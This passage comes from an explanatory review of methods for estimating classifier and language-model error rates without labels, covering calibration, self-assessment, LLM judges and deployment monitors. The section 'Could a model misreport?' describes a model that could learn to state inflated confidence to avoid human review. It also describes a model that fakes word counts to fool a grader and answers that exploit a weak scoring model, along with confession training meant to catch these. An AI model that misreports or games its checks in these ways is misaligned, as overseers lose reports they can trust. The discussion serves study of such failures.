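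The regression approach works if real changes affect accuracy in the same way as the artificial ones. Suppose the altered sets are all blurred, and accuracy falls by 20 percentage points at a distance of 10 units. A new camera with different colours might also produce a distance of 10 units but lower accuracy by only 2 points. Garg and colleagues raise this objection and report that the approach failed on a real change of data. An engineer could include altered colours too, but would have to know in advance that colours would change.

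AutoEval also needs a new regression for every classifier. MetaEvaluator, the system in *Learning to Evaluate*, avoids most of this work by training one shared evaluator on how the accuracies of a pool of reference models respond to changes in the data. It gives each model a short list of numbers that describes its peculiarities. For a new model, it has to learn only those numbers, which takes a minute or two instead of the roughly three hours that methods with retraining need.

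The researchers built the training material from about 3.4 million synthetic database questions and 2.5 million synthetic images, at an estimated cost of under $1,000. They then tested MetaEvaluator on models outside the reference pool. The table shows the average errors of its accuracy estimates, in percentage points.

| Method | Writing database queries | Classifying images |
|---|---|---|
| MetaEvaluator | 3.7 | 3.8 |
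| Averaging accuracy on the most similar labelled data sets | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| AutoEval | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Difference of confidences | 15.9 | 16.6 |
| ATC | 17.7 | 17.5 |

MetaEvaluator was also off by an average of 4.7 points on language models for which only the text output is available, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. This is much better than the alternatives, but an average error of about 4 points is still too large for many systems. If a system's true error rate is 2%, an estimate of 6% would be typical.

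The method depends on data from similar cases. The average error rose from 3.1 to 7.5 points when the reference pool covered less than a quarter of the architectures in the test, and to 6.8 points when the researchers cut the coverage of the training material to a quarter or less. A new model must also first run on labelled data sets so that the evaluator can adjust to it. Only the final batch has no labels.

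### Upper limits from a hostile critic

The methods described so far each give a single estimate of the error rate, which may be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg's disagreement discrepancy (2023) is meant to give an upper limit instead. ODD, described earlier, is based on this method. Both use a critic that agrees with the classifier on old data and disagrees with it as often as possible on new data.

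The reasoning treats the true labels as the answers of another classifier, so that the error rate is the rate of disagreement with the truth. If this rises by no more than disagreement with the critic, then

$$e_{\text{new}} \le e_{\text{old}} + (c_{\text{new}} - c_{\text{old}}),$$

where $e$ is the error rate and $c$ is the rate of disagreement with the critic. This assumption takes the place of new labels.

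That assumption is more demanding when the critic has less freedom to choose its answers. But a critic that could compute anything might agree with the classifier on every old item and contradict it on every new one, giving a useless limit of 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore allow only simple critics, which work from either the classifier's internal features or its final output scores. The output scores contain less information, so critics that use them have fewer ways to disagree. The resulting limit is lower, but the true error rate is more likely to exceed it.

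The formula also needs a margin for sampling error, which can be large. If we accept a 1% chance that the calculated limit is too low, the margin is about 11 percentage points with 1,000 old and 1,000 new items, and 3.4 points with 10,000 of each. The limit in the earlier ODD example was 25% before adding this margin, so an engineer with 1,000 of each could claim only that the error rate was below 36%.

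The critic is trained to agree with the classifier on old items and disagree with it on new ones, and these goals conflict when a new item looks just like an old one. Mishra and Liu improved the method with ODD, which drops the disagreement goal for new items that resemble old ones. It finds these items with the same kind of old-or-new classifier that reweighting uses. This adds the assumption that the classifier being evaluated is no worse on these familiar-looking items than it used to be. The assumption would fail if, for example, a fraudster copied the pattern of an honest payment.

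They compared the methods on changes to several image benchmarks and one set of online comments. The table leaves out models with domain-adversarial training, which makes a model's internal representations of old and new data as alike as possible. A prediction counts as safe here if it does not overstate the classifier's accuracy.

| Method | Average distance from true accuracy | Safe predictions | Average overstatement when unsafe |
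|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% | 8.2 points |
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% | 11.9 points |
| ODD, output scores | 11.9 points | 93% | 2.9 points |
| Disagreement discrepancy, output scores | 15.3 points | 99% | 1.7 points |
| ODD, internal features | 25.4 points | 99% | 3.1 points |

ATC's estimates were the closest to the true accuracy on average, but they were too high in more than two-thirds of the tests. An engineer who must not underestimate the error rate would do better with either of the bounds, even though they are further from the true accuracy. ODD's bounds are tighter than the original method's but fail slightly more often.

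Mishra and Liu set the margin for sampling to allow a failure rate of at most 1%, but the version of ODD that uses output scores failed in about 7% of the tests. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, so one of the assumptions was probably false in some cases. Mishra and Liu suspect that the old-or-new classifier overestimated how similar the two sets of data were. The original method, with the same margin, failed in about 1% of the tests.

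Both methods were much less reliable for models with domain-adversarial training, which is meant to help a model cope with the change. With output scores, only 73% of ODD's predictions and 75% of the original method's were safe. The critic works from the model's representations. When these are nearly the same for old and new data, the critic's predictions can't differ from the model's on new data without also differing on old data. If the training has removed information the model needed to get the new items right, the critic can't detect the loss, and the limit comes out too low.

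## Language models reporting their own errors

An engineer can ask a language model how likely its answer is to be right, and treat the reply like a classifier's confidence score. If a model gives 1,000 answers with a mean confidence of 0.92 and the scores are calibrated, the expected number of errors is

$$1{,}000 \times (1 - 0.92) = 80.$$

If errors on different questions are unrelated, the actual number of wrong answers will usually fall between about 63 and 97 because of chance variation. But if the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points, about 180 answers are wrong.

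### Four ways to get a confidence score

The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence in its answer as a percentage. This works with any model that outputs text, but the percentage may carry little information. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small agent, a language model that works through a task in steps. When set to give its most likely output, the agent reported exactly 50% confidence at the start of every task in a 64-task trial.

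The engineer can instead show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability it assigns to the word "true". The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of right answers in the batch. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), work by Kadavath and colleagues showed that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can evaluate their own answers. Later training can make calibration worse. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chart of GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers, which were well calibrated after its initial training on text but less so after reinforcement learning.

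Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, relies on repeated sampling. The engineer puts the same question to the model several times, groups the replies that mean the same thing, and measures how widely they are spread:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of replies in group $k$. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" belong to one group. If seven of ten replies name Canberra and three name Sydney, the entropy is 0.61. If all ten name the same city, it is zero. Entropy is not a probability of error, so the engineer has to find out from old labelled questions how often answers with a given entropy are wrong. Another option is to treat the share of the commonest meaning, here 70%, as a confidence score.

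Finally, the engineer can ask the model, before it starts, how likely it is to succeed. Kadavath and colleagues called this P(IK), the "probability that I know". Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) extend it to long tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where the model predicts its probability of success. An average prediction of 70% over 100 tasks implies an estimated 30 failures. Of the four methods, only this one can stop an agent from wasting time on a task it will fail.

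### Errors that repeat every time

Repeated sampling can help detect errors when a model has no stable answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and got three different dates, all wrong. But when they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", every reply was "2" or "3". The right answer is 1, so the frequency of the more common reply would have been a bad estimate of the chance that it was right.

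The example below shows what this does to a batch of 1,000 questions, taking the commonest reply as the model's answer.

| Replies to the question | Questions | Errors implied by the replies | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same, and right | 840 | 0 | 0 |
| Commonest reply appears 70% of the time | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Always the same, and wrong | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 30 | 90 |

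The estimated error rate is 3% and the true rate is 9%. Taking a hundred samples per question instead of ten wouldn't change the estimate, because the first and last rows look identical. Each sample acts like another member of an ensemble, and every member gets the 60 questions wrong.

A model that works differently may not make the same error. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, reliably counts the Ds by spelling the word letter by letter. Comparing the two models' answers would therefore show that they disagree.

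### Agents' predictions of success

Kaddour and colleagues gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models from late 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires substantial changes across several files and includes tests to check whether the changes work. Separate agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, others saw part of the work in progress, and others reviewed the finished patch. None could see the test results.

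| Model | Actual success | Predicted a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | After reviewing the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Error estimates based on the reviews of finished patches would have been far too low. The reviews implied 27 failures for GPT-5.2-Codex, which failed 65 tasks, and 23 for Gemini 3 Pro, which failed 78.

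Claude's estimate three-quarters of the way through is off by only 10 points, but that is probably luck. Its average estimate fell from 58% to 17%, passing the true rate of 27%. It fell further on tasks that succeeded (46 points) than on tasks that failed (38 points), so the growing doubt was not a response to real problems.

The reviews were also poor at showing which patches would fail. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher estimate only 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one case where the patch failed, the agent that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success and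 named the main risk, while the agent that reviewed the patch estimated 82%.

Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced their average calibration error from 42 to 30 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 37 to 24 for Claude. For example, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix for a library catalogue an 85% chance of working, but the fix failed. A bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would drop the new field.

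For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the instruction lowered the estimates by about the same amount on good and bad patches. Rescaling the ordinary estimates to fit known outcomes worked much better, with a calibration error of 1 point. But rescaling requires labels. Because this model's estimates barely separated successes from failures, rescaling mostly replaces their average with the known success rate, so an engineer would learn almost as much from the old success rate alone.

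In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found overconfidence on easier tasks as well. They asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. Newer and larger models generally did no better, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as the models became more capable.

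Barkan and colleagues also asked ten models for a new estimate after every tool call on 500 longer programming tasks. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, whereas Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell in Kaddour and colleagues' test. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also asked different questions. Barkan and colleagues asked the working model about its own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for signs of confusion in the record of the work. If the wording of the question can change the average estimate by tens of points, a calibration test applies only to the wording that was tested.

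A model's stated confidence should be more informative than a trivial measure that doesn't use the model's self-assessment, but sometimes it is not. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* compared repeated attempts at the same simulated household tasks by an agent with 7 billion parameters. The agent's stated confidence ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 65% of the time, while the number of steps taken so far did so 75% of the time. For a model twice the size, the figures were 65% and 68%.

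### How often models guess

The crudest report of low confidence is "I don't know". It is a useful warning only if the model gives it when it would otherwise be wrong. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes the current AA-Omniscience test, in which each model gets 3,000 factual questions and can't use tools. The firm reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly. The rest of those questions are mostly ones it declined to answer.

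In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol.

These guessing rates are not error rates. A model that knows 90 answers out of 100 and guesses wrongly on the other ten has a guessing rate of 100% but an error rate of 10%. A model that knows 20, guesses wrongly on 20 and refuses the other 60 has a guessing rate of 25% but an error rate of 20%. We can work out error rates from the firm's other figures. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes an overall score that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. The published scores match the percentage right minus the percentage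 wrong, so subtracting a model's score from its percentage right gives its error rate.

| Model | Right | Guessing rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but about a fifth of its answers were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon was rarely wrong when it answered, but it declined about half the questions. GPT-6.2 Astra got more right than Claude Opus 5.5, so despite its higher guessing rate, it was wrong on at most about 21% of all questions.

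Guessing has become less common in some model families. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, reported guessing rates of 81% for GPT-5, 64% for Grok 4 and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The newest models may therefore be better at predicting their own success than those Kaddour and colleagues tested.

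Other tests use "hallucination rate" for very different quantities. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company changed to 2% on launch day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). OpenAI said its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of the released model's performance. Neither figure is comparable with Artificial Analysis' 51% for the same model, and an engineer couldn't use any of the three as the error rate of a particular product. All of these tests also needed known correct answers, and they measure how far to trust a model's refusals on questions like those in the test.

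### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to both stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training data. Suppose we used the pretrained model to sort statements into valid and wrong ones, calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Let $m$ be the share that it would sort wrongly in a test with equal numbers of each. Kalai and colleagues prove that the share of wrong statements in the model's own output is at least

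$$2m - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $|V|/|E|$ is the ratio of valid to wrong statements, which is small when a question has many possible wrong answers. The last term, $\delta$, measures one kind of miscalibration, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. A well-calibrated pretrained model must therefore produce errors wherever valid and wrong statements are hard to tell apart.

Birthdays are a clear case because they can't be inferred from other facts about a person. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how likely the next item is to be new. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern people whose birthdays are not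 in the training data, so the model can only guess.

This gives an estimate of a language model's error rate without checking any of its answers, but it needs a lot of data. The full theorem subtracts another term, about 33 percentage points for 100,000 training examples and 4 points for ten million. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the bound is below zero, and so useless, with 100,000 examples and about 15% with ten million, before subtracting $\delta$. The theorem also assumes that the facts follow no pattern and that users ask about the same mix of people as the training text. It doesn't cover later training, which can teach a model to decline to answer.

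Later training often rewards guessing instead. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each mistake. An answer with probability $c$ of being right then has an expected score of $c - (1-c)\,t/(1-t)$, which is positive only when $c$ is greater than $t$. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is 9 points. (For 75%, they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

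Artificial Analysis (2025) made a similar argument when it introduced its test. Its overall index of model intelligence now gives a 10% weight to accuracy on the test and 5% to avoiding guesses. Under these weights, a model that gets half the questions right and guesses wrong on half of the rest gains from another guess only if that guess has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right. This is much stricter than ordinary grading, but the test is only one of nine in the index.

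### What a detector can't learn from true statements

A separate program might be able to detect a language model's false statements. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) studies an idealised version of this task. The detector is given a collection of "languages", which are sets of statements, any of which might be the set of all true statements. It receives true statements one at a time, without end, and must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever outputs a false statement.

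The paper proves that this is as hard as identifying the true language from examples, a problem Gold posed in 1967. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many examples, it settles on the right language and never changes its guess. According to *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), this is impossible even for the collection of all regular languages, which are among the simplest formal languages.

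For example, suppose the true statements are either all the whole numbers or only those up to some unknown limit, and the model outputs every whole number. The detector receives the numbers from 1 to 10 over and over. If the limit is 10, it must eventually flag the model as hallucinating. But 11 may then appear, followed by many repetitions of the numbers from 1 to 11, then 12, and so on. If there is no limit, the detector can keep raising false alarms forever.

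Labelled false statements remove the problem. Once the detector receives "12, false", it can conclude that the model hallucinates, because the model outputs 12. The paper proves that detection is always possible, in the same idealised sense, if the detector eventually receives every possible statement labelled true or false. The detector can answer "no hallucination" until it receives a statement labelled false that the model produces, and then change its answer.

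The theorem doesn't rule out estimating how often a particular model is wrong on ordinary questions. It concerns a detector that must succeed for every language in the collection, whatever the order of the examples, and a single false statement counts as a hallucination. Its practical lesson is that developers should give a detector examples of errors as well as correct text.

A related claim is that no language model can avoid hallucinating. According to *The System Hallucination Scale*, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that no language model can match a computable ground truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that one could easily build a model that never hallucinates. It would answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise output "I don't know". The proof and the reply are compatible if "I don't know" counts as a mismatch but not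 as a hallucination.

### Models as judges

When a language model grades another model's answers, the share it marks wrong is an estimate of the error rate. If the grader has reference answers to compare with, someone already has the ground truth. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers had no reference answers, as is usual in deployment.

Language models used as judges tend to be too lenient. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) used 13 models to grade the answers of nine others. Only the largest and best judges came reasonably close to human graders, and even their scores differed from the human scores by up to 5 points. Thakur and colleagues also warn that a high rate of agreement with humans can hide large differences in the scores. For example, two judges can each agree with humans on 95 of 100 answers and still give scores 10 points apart. If 90 of the answers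 are right, a judge that accepts five wrong answers gives a score of 95%, while one that rejects five right answers gives 85%.

An engineer who knows a judge's accuracies on right and wrong answers can correct its error count with the label-shift formula given earlier. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge marks 60% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones as wrong, it will mark 78 in total, which the formula corrects to 100. But if the next batch also has 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and covers a harder subject, where the judge marks only 40% of the wrong answers as wrong, the total will be 58, and the corrected estimate of the error rate will be 6.6% instead of 10%.

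Judges may also apply standards other than the ones in their instructions. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that language models often interpret grading criteria in their own way and mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. The paper also notes that the human scores used to validate judges can be inconsistent. Three studies that used the same benchmark of summaries each gave their judges a different definition of "fluency", and only one used the definition given to the human graders.

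A model that judges its own work may also show self-preference, which means rating that work above equally good or better work by others. This can happen without favouritism, because the model may not recognise what makes another version better. If it could, it might have produced something similar itself.

Evidence on whether models favor their own code is mixed. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 percentage points higher than those of other models, but Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about every model's patches. Using a judge from another company may therefore remove some bias without making the error estimate accurate. Agreement among models is not a safe guide either. Before work began, the study's three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of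 those shared predictions were correct.

### Could a model misreport?

The wrong self-reports described so far could all be estimation errors, but training can also reward a model for misreporting its confidence. Suppose a company sends every answer with a stated confidence below 80% to a human reviewer, then trains the model to get more answers through without review. The model could learn to state 85% confidence for every answer, even though no one intended this. A calibration test run before that training would no longer apply.

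Barkan and colleagues provide some evidence that models' overconfidence affects their decisions as well as their stated estimates. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, with a gain of one dollar for success and a loss of one dollar for failure. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half. The models accepted or declined contracts roughly as an agent would if it believed its own stated probabilities. Models that overstated their chances accepted too many contracts and lost money as a result.

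A model's decisions sometimes indicated its error rate better than its stated confidence did. After several contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of those offered, in line with its real success rate, but its predicted success rate had fallen much less. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference to risk aversion. The share of contracts it declined was therefore roughly equal to its failure rate, whereas its average stated confidence would have led an engineer to underestimate its failures. That match depends on the stakes, since a larger penalty for failure would presumably have led the model to decline more contracts.

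OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company tried to remove a model's incentive to misreport its errors. It trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, a "confession", after its main answer. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty alone. The score has no effect on the reward for the main answer, so admitting a fault does not reduce that reward.

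In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence without checking the counts, which might have fooled a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

This training doesn't require labels for whether the model broke an instruction. OpenAI reasons that a true account, backed by evidence, is usually easier to produce than an invented one that the scoring model would accept. To test this, researchers deliberately used a weak scoring model for both the main answers and the confessions. The main answers increasingly exploited its weaknesses, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all of its violations. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with little computation and data.

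Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of all runs. This headline figure doesn't give the share of violations that the model confessed to, which also depends on how often it broke instructions. In 1,000 runs, 4.4% is 44 unconfessed violations. If the model broke instructions in 500 of those runs, it confessed to 91% of its violations, but if it did so in only 100, it confessed to 56%.

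Nearly all the misses occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake. This suggests that models rarely hid errors deliberately, but confessions, like repeated sampling, miss errors that a model makes consistently. A model that always counts two Ds in "DEEPSEEK" won't report that count as an error. The method is better suited to finding shortcuts and violated instructions, which often leave traces in the model's output, than to counting factual errors.

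False confessions also matter more in ordinary use, where violations are rarer than in a stress test. Suppose a model breaks an instruction in 10 of 1,000 runs and confesses to nine of them, but confesses wrongly in 2% of the other runs. It will confess about 29 times, and about 20 of those confessions will be false. To estimate the error rate from that count, an engineer has to measure how often the model confesses wrongly and how often it fails to confess a violation, using a labelled sample of ordinary work.

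## Monitoring a deployed system: alarms, audits and standards

To use an error estimate as a monitor, engineers have to choose how many items go into each estimate, how high the estimate must be to raise an alarm, what happens after an alarm, and how many false alarms they can tolerate.

### Quick alarms and false alarms

Suppose a system handles 1,000 items a day and is normally wrong on 5% of them. The engineers want to know if the error rate doubles to 10%, so they set an alarm for when a batch's estimated error rate reaches 8%. The table compares four batch sizes, assuming that the estimate is as accurate as a count with true labels, so that chance is the only source of noise.

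| Batch size | Checks in 30 days | Expected false alarms in 30 days | Average number of items from the doubling to the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 38 | 130 |
| 200 | 150 | 7 | 230 |
| 500 | 60 | 0.2 | 530 |
| 1,000 | 30 | under 0.01 | 1,010 |

With batches of 100, the alarm catches the doubling in about three hours but also gives 38 false alarms a month. With batches of 500, it takes about half a day and gives one false alarm about every six months. The right batch size depends on what an alarm triggers. The higher rate of false alarms may be tolerable if each one only prompts somebody to label a few dozen items, but not if each one stops a production line. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day monitoring periods with different batch sizes, warns that engineers who get too many alarms start to ignore them or switch them off.

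A label-free estimate can also be biased, and larger batches don't reduce the bias. Suppose the method detects only half of the new errors and so estimates the doubled error rate at 7.5%. With the same chance variation as before, a batch of 500 would set off the alarm about 36% of the time, a batch of 1,000 about 29%, and a very large batch almost never.

False alarms also add up over time. If a daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) points out that ordinary statistical tests assume a sample size fixed in advance, which continuous monitoring violates. It proposes an "anytime-valid" test, which limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. A crude way to get this guarantee is to allow a 2.5% chance of a false alarm on the first day, 1.25% on the next, and so on, so that the total never exceeds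 5%, but later alarms then need ever stronger evidence. Practical methods use the 5% allowance more efficiently.

Many engineering teams watch for changes in the input data instead of estimating the error rate. Leest and colleagues note that such changes correlate only weakly with losses in performance. A short delay in updating one column may do much more harm than a fault that blanks out a whole group of columns. The monitors below are designed to detect only the harmful changes.

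### Approving a classifier for new data

With most alarms, a system counts as healthy until there is evidence against it. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach to using an existing classifier on new, unlabelled data. The filter approves it only if there is strong evidence that the classifier's accuracy on the new data is no more than an agreed margin below its accuracy on the old test data. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, which could mean that the classifier is unsuitable or just that there are too few items.

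The filter uses a small model, trained on old labelled items, that estimates the probability that an answer is right from twelve features of the classifier's output, such as its highest confidence score. A statistical test then compares the average estimate for old test items with the average for new items.

Pouget and colleagues ran nearly 29,000 trials on satellite images of land use, with a margin of zero and a 5% significance level. The filter approved the classifier in none of the roughly 8,400 trials where it was at least 3 percentage points less accurate on the new data, and in more than 80% of those where it was at least 3 points more accurate. But the trials combined three trained copies of one classifier and 46 sets of new data with different portions of the old data, so the finding of zero approvals is based on far fewer independent cases than the number of trials.

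The 5% limit on wrong approvals holds only if the estimated probabilities are calibrated on the new data, or if the engineer knows how far off they are. Pouget and colleagues therefore suggest labelling a small sample from time to time and adjusting the margin. Suppose the agreed margin is 5 points and, according to the sample, the filter overstates accuracy by 1 point on old data and 3 points on new data. The apparent drop is then 2 points smaller than the real one, so the engineer should reduce the margin to 3 points. Pouget and colleagues did not make this adjustment in their own trials.

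They designed the filter for covariate shift and say it doesn't address label shift. They also warn that it concerns average accuracy, so it doesn't cover safety-critical uses where individual failures matter.

### Watching a stream of predictions

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) presents an alarm for data that arrive continuously. A second model is trained to predict the size of the first model's error on each item. These predictions are usually poor, so the alarm uses them only to flag items that probably have large errors, with a cut-off chosen from old labelled data so that few flags are false.

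For example, suppose the second model flags 10% of old items. Large errors make up 8 percentage points and false flags the other 2. If it later flags 18% of items, and false flags are still at most 2% of all items, at least 16% of items now have large errors. The alarm goes off if the increase from 8% to 16% exceeds the margins for sampling error and any tolerance the engineer allows.

The limit on false alarms depends on that assumption about false flags. If many harmless but unusual items arrive, false flags could rise to 10% of all items and trigger a false alarm, with no increase in large errors. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic settings, though they don't claim that it always holds exactly.

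Tests on four data sets used thousands of artificial changes, created by hiding part of the training data from the model and reintroducing it later. The alarm detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the second model's predicted errors detected 67%, with 41% false alarms.

The alarm was less effective with natural changes. Models were trained to predict income from the 2014 census records of one US state, then applied to other states and years. The alarm detected only 48% of the increases in error rate, though just 2% of its alarms were false. Any increase counted as harmful, however small, so some of the missed ones were probably minor. When the alarm did go off, it did so an average of about 430 records after the change.

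An alarm of this kind is therefore worth acting on, but the absence of one is not very reassuring. If there was a 50% chance beforehand that a move to a new state would raise the error rate, the absence of an alarm lowers that chance to about 34%. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) similarly argues that, for decisions whose labels arrive one to six months late, label-free monitoring can be reliable but has blind spots that its designers should describe.

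The alarm is also slow to react when a system has worked well for a long time, because it tracks the average since monitoring began. Suppose the normal error rate is 5%, the engineer tolerates an increase of 2 percentage points, and the rate suddenly jumps to 15%. Even without a margin for sampling error, it takes 26 bad batches to push the average above 7% after 100 good ones, and 76 after 300. An engineer could restart the average every month, but would then have to divide the false-alarm allowance among the months.

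### A second opinion on brain scans

The monitor in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* raises alarms about individual scans. Five models, trained on 18,370 scans to detect bleeding in the brain, check the output of a commercial program that US regulators have cleared. They don't need access to the program's internals, which its maker keeps private. The researchers tested the monitor on 2,919 scans with known diagnoses.

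| | Program right | Program wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the program | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Disagreement among the six programs was clearly informative, but all six agreed on 138 of the monitored program's 592 errors (23%). The paper describes these as a small share of all scans, about 4%, though the 23% is more relevant to a radiologist who wants to know how many errors the monitor would miss. Most of these errors involved very faint bleeding or something that looked very much like blood.

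The researchers set different alarm thresholds for the program's two answers. A "bleeding" result triggered an alarm if two or fewer of the five models agreed with it, and a "no bleeding" result only if none did. They calculated the effect at three levels of prevalence, close to those among their hospital's emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients. The gains in the table are relative increases in accuracy and depend on radiologists correcting the errors that the monitor flags.

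| Patients with bleeding | Gain, "bleeding" results | False alarms, "bleeding" results | Gain, "no bleeding" results | False alarms, "no bleeding" results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

For "no bleeding" results, the researchers found that the gains clearly outweighed the false alarms only at the highest prevalence. At the lowest prevalence, the program was already right about 98% of the time, so there were few errors to find. The alarms would correct roughly 4 errors per 1,000 scans and raise about 14 false alarms. Comparing these two figures directly treats a missed bleed and an unnecessary second look as equally bad, but a hospital might accept three or four unnecessary looks to catch one bleed.

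### Robots that check their own assumptions

A robot's planning software relies on assumptions, for example that the camera is working and that objects stay where they are. In assumption-alignment tracking, the robot continually checks these assumptions and uses the results to predict whether it will finish its task. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots and on a real robot arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table.

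The prediction starts from the time the remaining work would take if every assumption held. For the robot arm, this is about 9 seconds per move. The software then finds earlier runs in which similar assumptions failed and looks at how much longer than planned the work took:

$$\text{predicted total time} = \text{time so far} + \text{planned remaining time} \times \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is the slowdown in the earlier runs. If 100 seconds have passed and ten moves remain, the planned remaining time is 90 seconds. With a slowdown of 2.5, the predicted total is 325 seconds, so the robot expects to miss the deadline. Because the earlier runs had different slowdowns, the method gives a probability of success and not just a yes or no.

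Robots have an advantage over many other systems because the true outcome is known within minutes. Their training runs therefore come with labels, and the self-assessment is meant to predict the outcome early enough to act on it.

Cao and colleagues also included progress checks, such as the robot's average speed so far. In the navigation and block tasks, the assumption checks predicted failure much earlier than the progress checks. In one simulation, they added noise to the robot's camera midway through a run. Predictions from the assumption checks changed at once, but those from the progress checks stayed high for a long time because the robot had been doing well.

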